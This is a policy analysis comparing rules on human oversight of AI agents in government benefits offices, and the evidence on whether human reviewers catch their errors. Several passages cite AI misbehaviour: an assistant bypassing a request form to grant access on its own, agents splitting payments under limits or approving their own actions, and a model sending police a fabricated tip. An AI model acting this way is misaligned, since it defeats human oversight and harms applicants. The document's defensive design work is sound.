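In *Design*, the part of the addendum that contains AGT.3.4, the agency advises linking each kill switch to an operational control. The benefits office might decide, for example, that the switch also freezes pending payments and suspends applicants' deadlines. The criterion leaves the office to decide how fast the switch must work, who may use it and what must happen before a restart. The incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are more detailed about restarts.

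The Canadian guide advises placing the kill switch outside the agent. It also proposes measures of recovery, such as how long staff take to pause an agent, how long they take to fix the problem and how many cases the problem affected. An office could measure all of these in a drill.

Oklahoma goes further by basing an agent's permissions on whether its actions can be undone or remedied. Agencies must classify each action as reversible, conditionally reversible or irreversible. An agent can't take an irreversible action by itself unless the agency has tested a way to roll it back or remedy it. If no remedy exists, a person must approve the action each time.

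The drafting is awkward because the standard defines an irreversible action as one whose effects no documented procedure can fully reverse. Presumably a partial remedy is enough, which would make the rule useful, though this isn't explicit in the standard. An office can't undo the week an applicant spent without rent money, but it can have an emergency payment ready and show that the procedure works.

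### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about the person doing the overseeing. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The company that provides the system must design it so that the overseer can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
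- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A separate article covers the organization that uses the system. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the law requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. A benefits office would control these conditions. A vendor can provide an override button, but caseworkers also need the office's permission to use it.

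Article 14's provision on automation bias is fairly weak. It requires systems to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. It is still stronger than M-25-21, which doesn't mention automation bias.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve an action before the system takes it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some uses in areas such as policing and border control are exempt. For an AI agent that handles benefits, EU data protection law may matter more because it requires meaningful human involvement in some automated decisions.

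None of the Article 14 duties apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist on human intervention. EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight of high-risk processing and accepts a lighter approach where the risk is lower.

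Singapore's IMDA offers more practical advice on the reviewer's task. It recommends short approval requests that give the context, instead of long logs or raw data. A simple request may need only a yes or no, but if the agent proposes a plan, the reviewer may do better to edit it. In the benefits office, a caseworker could add a check on the applicant's second employer to the plan before the agent starts.

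The framework also calls for regular audits of human oversight. In the version it published in May, IMDA added that organizations should monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond to it. Oklahoma requires agencies to monitor "overreliance by users" but doesn't specify what to measure.

If caseworkers override 1% of an agent's proposals, the agent may be very accurate, or the caseworkers may not be reading the files. Response times help distinguish the two. An office could collect override rates and response times from ordinary approval software, but neither replaces testing whether caseworkers catch planted errors.

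### How the rules compare

Canada has two rows in the table because its directive and its guide on agents differ in force.

| Rule | Does it bind, and whom? | Which actions need a person? | What evidence must or should exist? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of Oklahoma standard | Yes: state agencies | Ten listed types, including payments and effects on eligibility | Tamper-evident logs; for benefits, enough detail for an outsider to replay each consequential action | Suspension of the agent in specified cases; staff discipline up to dismissal |
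| Digital Transformation Agency addendum (Australia) | Best-practice guidance that agencies are "expected to apply" | Agency decides; intervention suggested for irreversible or high-risk actions | Records of decisions, agent actions and monitoring | No stated penalty |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat directive | Yes: about 97 federal institutions | Final decisions at levels III and IV | Published impact assessment; documented decisions | Measures that the Treasury Board chooses under the Financial Administration Act |
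| Government of Canada guide on agents | No: advice to federal employees | Actions that change a system, unless low-impact and trivially reversible | Logs the agent can't change, including approvals | None of its own |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes, once it applies: mainly providers, with related duties for users, including public bodies | Matches from remote biometric identification; no general rule of prior approval | Automatic logs, which users generally keep for at least six months | Fines; each member state decides how far they apply to public bodies |
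| IMDA framework (Singapore) | No: guidance for any organization | High-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions | Logs and audits of human oversight | None |

Australia's criteria use the word "must", but the Digital Transformation Agency presents the whole document as best-practice guidance. When it released the parent standard, agencies were only "encouraged" to begin applying it, according to GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard*. An Australian agency that ignored AGT.1.2 would be expected to explain why, but the criterion sets no penalty.

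The quality of the evidence also varies. Oklahoma has the most demanding requirement, that an independent third party be able to replay an agent's consequential actions. Australia suggests prompting a model to "think step-by-step" and keeping the result as a record of its reasoning. A model's explanations can be unreliable, so an office should treat the log of queries and actions as the better evidence.

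There is little evidence of how these policies work in practice. Oklahoma's standard, Australia's addendum and Canada's directive contain no results from agencies that have applied them. The Canadian guide has two case studies, but they name no department and give no figures. Singapore provides more evidence. IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and included case studies from business and from GovTech, the government's technology agency. One describes how Google and the Singapore government tested agents that operate a computer. This shows that officials have experience with agents, but not how well human reviewers perform.

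Canada may eventually provide better evidence, because its directive requires departments to publish information on how effective their systems are.

### What a federal definition could copy

OMB could adopt most of Oklahoma's envelope without a change in the law. The envelope would restore the list of actions that M-24-10 required, in a more usable form that includes thresholds and a responsible official. OMB could just as easily adopt the rules on suspending agents that have no owner and keeping logs that an outsider can replay.

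Oklahoma's central approval would be harder for the federal government to copy. The state requires central approval for all agency IT purchases and projects, so it makes sense for one CIO to classify every AI agent. Federal agencies make most such decisions themselves. The nearest equivalent would be each agency's Chief AI Officer, who is closer to the work but may be less independent, being employed by the agency that wants to use the agent.

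Canada's directive is the closest in legal form to M-25-21, since both are instructions from the center of government to its own departments. OMB could copy the directive's coverage of partial automation and of pilots that affect real people, as well as the guide's advice to plan how much oversight an agent will need and who will provide it. It could not copy the Treasury Board's sanctions as directly, because they depend on a Canadian statute.

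The EU model depends most on its legal system. An American agency could write Article 14's five abilities and Singapore's override and response times into a contract. But the duty on companies and the fines come from EU legislation, and M-25-21 has authority over a vendor only through the agency that hires it.

OMB would also have to choose between Oklahoma's list of actions and Canada's levels of impact. The list suits AI agents better, because an impact level applies to a whole system, even if that system handles both wage queries and payments. The list's main fault is that it covers too much, including every letter. Canada's exception for low-impact, trivially reversible actions would fix much of this if the agency had to show that an action qualified.

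## Does human review catch errors, and must a person approve each action?

Under Oklahoma's standard, a caseworker would have to approve every claim before the benefits agent could pay it. Her approval protects applicants and public money only if she notices the claims that are wrong. Most research on whether people notice such mistakes concerns software that gives advice, and its findings are fairly discouraging. Studies of people who supervise agents, mainly programmers, have begun to appear. In the largest experiment, reviewers approved most of the dangerous actions the researchers planted.

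Human review improves some decisions a good deal, and somebody has to answer for a decision even when review doesn't improve it. But requiring a person to approve each action looks like a poor way to catch errors, and an office shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch errors until it has tested whether they do.

### What researchers knew before agents

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for such oversight. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. The 14 include Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases. The policymakers rarely cited evidence that these requirements work.

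Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore applies to a caseworker approving a claim, but much less to limits on the agent's authority or a switch that shuts it down.

An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having anyone click a button. "Meaningful" review asks for more. The policies that use the word suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green argues that none of these conditions does what policymakers hope:

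- Officials are already free to disagree in most high-stakes settings, and they often override the software in the wrong cases.
- Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.
- Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output, although training reduces some of it.

Automation bias can lead a person to do nothing because the system raised no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker might never open a case because the agent didn't refer it to her, or she might approve a refusal even though a payslip in front of her contradicts it.

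The evidence on public officials is mixed. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In simulated cases, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. But staff who used the Allegheny child-welfare score overrode many of its errors. Green mentions that result only briefly, but it deserves more attention because it suggests that experienced staff can sometimes do what oversight policies require.

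All of this research predates AI agents, as do the experiments covered by *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). This meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together.

People and AI together usually did better than people alone, with a medium to large average improvement (g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger when people had to choose among fixed options, which resembles approving or refusing a claim.

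Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, working together improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person deciding with the AI's advice |
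|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

The proposed explanation is that people who know a task well also know when to trust the AI, while those who know it less well overrule it at the wrong times.

As the software improves, review becomes more likely to add more errors than it removes, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to reverse by mistake. Suppose the benefits agent proposes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A caseworker who catches half the errors fixes 10. But if she also wrongly reverses more than 10 of the 980 correct proposals, about 1%, the final decisions contain more errors than the agent's proposals did. This count undervalues her review because it treats all mistakes alike. An applicant may wait a day if she holds up a correct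 payment, but could lose the income they live on if she doesn't stop a wrongful refusal.

The experiments measured overall performance, not the share of the AI's errors that people caught. They varied widely, with tasks involving hotel reviews, birds and medical images, and many took place under laboratory conditions. Their average result therefore can't predict how a caseworker will perform.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with newer, generative AI in 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so individual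 figures may be wrong. The overall pattern matches the earlier, conventional review, which is somewhat reassuring.

Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task. The comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement, but dividing it makes sense for a benefits office. The agent could compare wage records while the caseworker judges whether an applicant had good cause for missing a deadline, instead of both deciding the whole claim.

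### What happens when people supervise agents

Most of the new evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software for programmers. Many of these agents ask for permission before they execute a command, so their users already approve individual actions, as a strict human-in-the-loop rule would require caseworkers to do.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

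Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that judges each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From the published totals, one can work out how often the people and the software agreed:

| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The software missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers' review to the software would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. This result may underrate human reviewers, because someone who sees only a handful of requests a day might read them more carefully. She might also read them less carefully, knowing that software has already checked them. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

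Anthropic published these figures to justify switching its customers to auto mode, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm anything of their own, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Another difference is that a programmer can often recognize a dangerous command from its text, whereas a wrongful refusal of benefits may look exactly like a correct one until someone opens the wage record. So neither 13.6% nor 89% is a sensible estimate for a benefits office. The decline over a session is more likely to occur there too, because researchers have found the same pattern in a different setting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them.

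Ordinary use shows similar habits. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks bypassed. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and gave it more freedom as they gained experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the cause "approval fatigue."

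Independent researchers have found less dramatic but compatible results. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on the action's consequences and the task's importance, but also on time pressure and how much they trusted the agent. The researchers warn software designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

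They also describe an experiment by a researcher named Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences they would accept. The written policies blocked fewer overreaching actions than either other method. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. This weakens the case that authority limits will solve the problem, although an agency's lawyers and engineers should write better limits than one person working alone.

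Among programmers, records don't make up for weak approvals. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, and most found supervision demanding even when their workload fell. How much freedom an agent had also varied more between developers than between kinds of work. If the same pattern held in a benefits office, an applicant's protection would depend more on which caseworker had her file than on what the agent was about to do with it.

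### The gap in research on government

Nobody appears to have measured how well officials catch the errors of an agent doing government work. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 of the most cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government from 2019 to 2025. None studied an agentic system, and just over half didn't describe their system well enough for a reader to classify it. The researchers chose papers by citations, so they could have missed recent work with few citations.

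They argue that older findings don't transfer easily to agents. An official using a chatbot can review each answer before acting on it, but an agent can act across several systems without a review at each step. Many conclusions about automation bias also come from software that produces a number, and a fluent written explanation may persuade an official more than a score does. If so, experiments with risk scores could understate automation bias for the benefits agent, which can write a convincing but wrong summary of a case.

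Industry data has a different weakness. Anthropic can see how customers across many fields use agents through its general service, but only as individual tool calls, so it cannot reconstruct how they combine into longer sequences. It can follow whole tasks in its own coding product, but those tasks are programming work.

This evidence covers officials and people who supervise agents, but not officials who supervise agents. Caseworkers might do better than the testers did, because they know benefits law, deal with real people and can lose their jobs over a bad decision. But they would also face approval requests every working day for years, rather than for one session.

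### Three answers

Two of the answers come from the officials who disagreed in October 2026, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection and Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture, and the third comes from Green.

Phogat wants a human always in the loop. According to MeriTalk, he also wants agencies to use approved models, define their policies and workflows before they start, and keep personal and law enforcement information on their networks. He seems as concerned with responsibility as with accuracy. FedScoop reported that he compared using AI to giving a gun to a child and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences."

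Rojas called that arrangement untenable with present staffing. He would instead restrict agents' privileges and monitor the agents continuously, and he said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that today's models aren't mature enough unless an agency has a strong risk management framework, has analyzed its networks and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. He also wants better products from vendors and some national regulation. He described the approach as a balance that officials are still working out.

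Green would assume that an agency's human oversight doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise. Under his proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision must first make a written case that the algorithm suits the decision. It must also show that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves outcomes. The public or a democratically accountable body then reviews the case and decides whether the agency may proceed.

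He suggests testing the arrangement in a laboratory, with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it, and monitoring it after the agency adopts it. He doesn't want a person in every decision. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he thinks software should do most of the deciding, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. He wrote this about algorithms that make predictions, but an agency could apply the same reasoning to each action an AI agent takes.

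### Can the office undo the action?

A rule that a person must approve every action treats opening a file the same as stopping someone's benefits. Whether an office can undo an action probably matters more than anything else in deciding if it needs approval, but neither official drew that distinction in their reported remarks.

When an action is hard to reverse, such as a payment, approval beforehand may be the office's only good chance to prevent a loss, so even a reviewer who catches few errors is worth having. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. It also recommends a way to restore the earlier state, so that nobody has to catch every problem in advance. Despite its own experiment, Anthropic also advises customers to review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes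 to live systems.

Rojas's approach can accommodate this if the office doesn't let the agent take irreversible actions, such as sending payments. A person then has to take those actions, so the office still has a staffing problem, though a smaller one.

Reversing an agent's mistake also depends on somebody noticing it. An office can reopen a lapsed application in minutes, but only if the applicant complains or an employee checks. Applicants may not complain if they don't know that an agent closed their case, and the developers' record on auditing isn't encouraging. An office that lets an agent act first because it can correct mistakes later should be able to say how soon it would find them.

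### How many approvals can one person give?

Rojas is right that constant approval won't work, though there is stronger evidence for this than the cuts in staff and support he blamed. The testers' performance fell as requests accumulated, which suggests that an agency with plenty of reviewers could still get poor reviews if each faced a long stream of requests.

That supports requiring fewer approvals, but not eliminating them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of its plans. People may think harder about plans because they come up less often and matter more. But they may also reject plans as a matter of taste, or because the plans are worse than the individual commands, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. An agent following a sound plan can also still make a mistake in a single query that nobody reviews.

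Rojas's alternative also needs people, because someone has to read the agents' reports. A person skimming 200 reports is as open to automation bias as one approving 200 requests. His approach saves labor only if software does most of the monitoring and sends people the few cases that merit review.

### Does the agency know how many errors its check catches?

Of the three, only Green would require an agency to find out whether its reviewers catch errors. Phogat's rule guarantees that a person is present, but a person's presence didn't stop officials from believing bad facial recognition matches. An agency could follow the rule without knowing whether its reviewers stop one in 10 wrong decisions or nine in 10.

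Software monitoring has had better results so far, which supports Rojas's position, but the 89% figure came from obviously dangerous commands. The network monitoring he describes might well detect an agent that contacts an outside server. It would not detect an agent that refuses a valid claim using only the access it is supposed to have. To catch that error, an office needs to check the decision itself, and a second model that read the same incomplete file could easily repeat the mistake.

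Agencies also can't assume that the products they buy will support his approach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. With some agents that operate a web browser, the user couldn't easily intervene between giving an instruction and receiving the result. Most of the agents surveyed were not government systems. An agency can build controls around a product that lacks them, but it has to know they are missing.

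Green's requirement is harder to meet than it may look. The two meta-analyses suggest that many agencies could show that AI improves on what their staff do alone. Showing that staff can correct the AI is harder, and an agency might present the first result as proof of the second. The results would also go out of date quickly, because a vendor may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, and reviewers who learned to spot one model's mistakes may miss the next one's.

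Public review before adoption would be slow, and an office with a dozen minor agents shouldn't have to go through it for each one. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses, which answers most of that objection. The rest of his position is persuasive, because an agency that cites human review as its safeguard makes a factual claim about what its reviewers can do, and the agency is better placed than anyone else to test that claim.

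Testing might also improve review. Green notes that people sometimes do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. In a benefits office, this would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save, so it makes sense mainly for refusals and large payments. An office that compared its reviewers' performance with and without this step would know whether it was worth the extra time.

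### Who takes the blame?

Green also argues that oversight policies shift responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the employees who operate it, an objection that would hold even if reviewers caught most errors. In the first known case of its kind in the United States, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. He called the investigative work "sloppy," and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

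Green accepts that the detective could have investigated properly. It is harder to say the same of a caseworker who approves an agent's proposals all day at a pace her manager set. If she misses a wrong payment, the log will contain her name and the time she approved it. NIST's tenets call for this kind of record, which is useful but could make her easier to blame.

Phogat's comparison can support Green's argument. The person who hands over the gun is responsible, and in a benefits office that is whoever decided to use the agent, set its limits and assigned the reviewers. On this reading, Phogat's insistence on a human in the loop concerns the agency's duty more than the caseworker's. If "always in the loop" means only that an employee always signs off, senior officials can blame that employee.

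Rojas's approach carries less of this risk because no caseworker signs each action. It carries the opposite risk, that nobody below the head of the agency will seem to have made a harmful decision. Requiring a named sponsor for each agent, as Oklahoma does, is a reasonable response. It would be fairer still if the office also recorded how many cases it gave each reviewer and how reviewers had done in tests. After a wrong payment, an investigator could then ask the caseworker why she approved it and her manager why the office relied on a check it knew would miss most errors.

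## What would an oversight system for a government agent look like?

If reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, an office needs other ways to prevent, find and correct them. This is becoming a practical problem for benefits agencies. The Social Security Administration recently asked industry for ideas on an AI strategy that includes agents, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

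*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It argues that people must be able to trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. It finds few documented deployments that do all of this reliably.

The benefits office therefore has little to copy, but it could build a system in layers. The system would need written limits on the agent's authority, an agent identity with short-lived credentials, permission checks outside the model, approval gates, monitoring, sampled review, a way to stop the agent and undo its work, and a way to appeal to a person. Any layer can fail, so the office needs the others to catch what it misses.

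### Written limits and the authority ladder

The office could write down the agent's authority limits in the format of Oklahoma's action authority envelope. An engineer then has to turn each limit into a rule that a computer can enforce, because a document alone can't restrain software. Limits also go out of date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organization, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its permissions stay the same.

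Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organizations adopt AI, has proposed an "authority ladder" for federal agencies in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. It is his own proposal and has no official status. It has three levels:

- **Advisory:** the AI reads approved information and proposes outputs, and a person remains responsible for acting. Ordinary privacy, accuracy and review controls are enough.
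- **Bounded:** the agent takes reversible actions in a tightly limited environment. It needs short-lived credentials, minimal access, full logs and clear thresholds for approval.
- **Consequential:** the agent can change important records, contact outsiders without review or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before granting this authority, an agency should have an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, a quick way to revoke credentials and tested incident procedures.

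The benefits agent's actions would fall at different levels:

| What the agent does | Level | What the office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes wage records for a caseworker | Advisory | Allow it, and let her open the records |
| Adds a draft entry to a case file | Bounded | Allow it, and keep the earlier version |
| Requests payslips and sets a deadline | Consequential | Use a standard letter, and stop a missed deadline from closing the case automatically |
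| Approves and pays a claim | Consequential | Hold each payment for a day, and require approval above a set sum |
| Refuses a claim | Consequential | Let the agent prepare the file, but have a caseworker decide |
| Changes bank details | Consequential | Forbid it |

A routine letter ends up at the top level because the agent sends it without review. A wage query might also belong there, since Tsipursky includes agents that reach "sensitive networks". Classifying each action is more useful than classifying the agent as a whole, because the whole agent would count as consequential and the ladder would not distinguish a letter from a refusal.

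Tsipursky also wants every agent to come with an "authority statement" that lists its credentials, its access to data and networks, and the actions it can take without approval. Officials would have to approve any increase in that authority. This would help a buyer, but most of his controls for consequential agents are security measures, which wouldn't catch a well-isolated agent refusing a valid claim.

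*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on humanitarian aid, describes software that may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. The same rule suits benefits, but an applicant at the bottom of a queue can wait so long that the delay amounts to a refusal. The office should therefore also set a deadline for a caseworker to look at each case.

A single scale also mixes up what an agent can do with how closely a person supervises it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) puts these on separate five-level scales. The autonomy scale runs from a person commanding each step to a person only monitoring. The agency scale runs from an agent that can only work on text someone gives it to one that can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

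Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. A payment that a caseworker approved is as hard to recover as one the agent sent alone. They also argue that the less people supervise an agent, the less it should be able to change. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unattended, but they regard an agent that writes to official records at every step without sign-off as mostly theoretical for now. Their model is qualitative, so the office can't use it to decide whether a $500 payment needs approval.

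### Identity and permission checks

NIST's tenets call for an agent to have its own identity and short-lived credentials. This layer fails mostly because organizations neglect it. Kantara's list of risks includes dormant credentials that an attacker can use and identities that remain after an organization retires an agent. The office could reduce both risks by tying each credential to an open case and canceling it when the case closes.

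The permission check decides whether a particular request goes through. Safin and Balta call one form of it "tool fencing", which restricts what a tool accepts. For example, the payment tool could reject any sum above $500 and any bank account other than the one on file, whatever the model requests.

Models sometimes take shortcuts that nobody intended. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

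Permission checks also have a weakness, because most judge each request separately. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that the main risk is a series of permitted actions that together do something nobody authorized. With a limit of $500 per payment, the benefits agent could pay $1,500 in three installments and pass every check. It might do this only because smaller payments go through, without any intent to evade the limit.

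The payment system could prevent this by keeping a running total for each applicant. Other combinations are harder to anticipate, such as sending a letter to an old address, setting a short deadline and then closing the case. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main gaps in existing methods.

Tallam would also let the software do more than allow or deny a request. It could pause the agent, refer the matter to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the request, postpone it or reverse a completed action. A $700 payment could then wait for a caseworker instead of failing. Tallam, who is affiliated with the AI vendor Kamiwaza, tested the core of this software but not a full system with a live agent.

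### Approval gates

An agent should need a caseworker's approval only for actions where her judgment is worth the delay. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. The agent can wait for approval before it acts, show its results before it commits them, or run freely until a risk signal triggers human review. An office can use different arrangements for different tools.

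Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops every case at the same step, from an escalation, in which the agent decides it needs help. Escalation takes less staff time, but it can fail when the agent is confidently wrong and doesn't ask. The office could use checkpoints for refusals and large payments, and escalation for less serious matters. Ordinary software could also flag some cases, such as those where two records list different employers, regardless of the agent's confidence.

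One of Safin and Balta's examples shows how an office might relax a checkpoint. A public organization used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right unit. In one design, an expert approved every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the organization dropped that step and sent experts only the items that the software classified with low confidence.

That seems reasonable for internal mail, because the recipient can usually spot a document meant for someone else. But a refusal letter goes to an applicant, who may assume the office is right. Safin and Balta don't give the error rate at which the organization dropped the checkpoint, and another office would need that figure to follow the example.

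In their other example, an agent turns the written criteria of public funding programs into rules that a computer can apply, and no person signs off on each rule. Applicants can correct the description of their own project, and the system tells them when it can't establish whether they qualify. This example still deserves more caution, because a mistake in a rule could affect everyone who asks about that program. If the benefits office let an agent write eligibility rules, a person should check every one, because there would be few rules and each would apply to thousands of cases.

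A gate works only if the caseworker has an independent basis for judgment and the power to stop the action. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a human in the loop is no real control if that person gets the wrong evidence or is brought in after the consequential change. The caseworker should therefore check the wage record in the wage database, not only the agent's summary of it.

The office also needs proof that a person gave the approval. Biometric Update points out that the record is meaningless if the agent can click its own approve button. For riskier actions, the software could require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical security key. The approval should cover only what the caseworker saw, and it should expire. If she approves $900 on Monday and the agent changes the amount on Tuesday, the agent has to ask again.

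### How many actions can people review?

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose the office receives 4,000 applications a day and the agent takes six consequential actions on each. A reviewer needs two minutes per action and can review for six hours a day.

4,000 × 6 = 24,000 actions

24,000 × 2 minutes = 800 hours

800 ÷ 6 ≈ 133 reviewers

That is 12 minutes of review for each application. If caseworkers used to process an application in 12 minutes, the agent has saved no labor.

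Now suppose that 2% of the actions are wrong, which makes 480 errors a day, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. The office could review every action, a random 5%, or the 5% it considers most likely to be wrong. In the last column, that targeted 5% includes half of all the errors.

| | Review everything | Review 5% at random | Review a well-chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 24,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
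| Hours of review | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Reviewers needed | About 133 | About 7 | About 7 |
| Errors among the actions reviewed | 480 | 24 | 240 |
| Errors caught | 384 | About 19 | 192 |
| Errors missed | 96 | About 461 | 288 |

With good case selection, seven reviewers catch ten times as many errors as they would with random selection. Reviewing every case would double that number but take 20 times the staff. Seven reviewers using good selection still miss 288 errors a day, so the office shouldn't expect them to make the agent safe.

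The comparison probably overstates the benefit of full review, because it assumes that reviewers are as alert when one action in 50 is wrong as they are in the well-chosen 5%, where one in five is wrong. If the 133 reviewers caught only 40% of errors, they would miss 288, the same number as the seven who review the 5%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reversed 1% of the correct actions they saw, full review would create about 235 new errors and leave 331 in total. Selective review would create about 10 and leave 298.

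But assuming that the selected 5% of actions will contain half the errors is demanding. The office could start with cases where records conflict, the address has changed or the payment is unusually large. It would then have to measure how many errors it found this way.

Some errors also matter more than others, so the office should select cases for review by the consequences of an error as well as its likelihood. Suppose the agent proposes 400 refusals a day and a caseworker spends ten minutes properly reviewing each applicant's file. That work takes about 67 hours a day and requires 11 caseworkers. With the seven sample reviewers, the office needs 18 people.

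Some of the sample should still be random, because targeted selection finds the kinds of errors that the office expects. The agent might be mishandling self-employment income, for example, in a way that triggers no warning. If the office chose 200 actions a day at random, it would have 1,000 after five days, enough to estimate an error rate of 2% to within about one percentage point. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would find about 16 of the 20 in that sample, so the office would have to use its results from planted errors to correct for those they missed.

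Timing matters too. Reviewers should check the sampled payments during the one-day hold, before any money leaves.

### Monitoring, and checking the monitor

The office would use monitoring to find the cases worth reviewing. Software would track the agent's actions as they happen and alert a person when something looks wrong. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests unusual behavior and rising costs as signals.

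Parnes recommends relying on logs from the systems that receive the agent's requests and treating the agent's account as an unverified claim. The wage database's log would record which Social Security number the agent searched, whatever the agent wrote in its summary.

Even good records don't help if nobody reviews them in time. Parnes cites a case in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. In that time, an applicant could lose two monthly payments because an agent wrongly closed their case.

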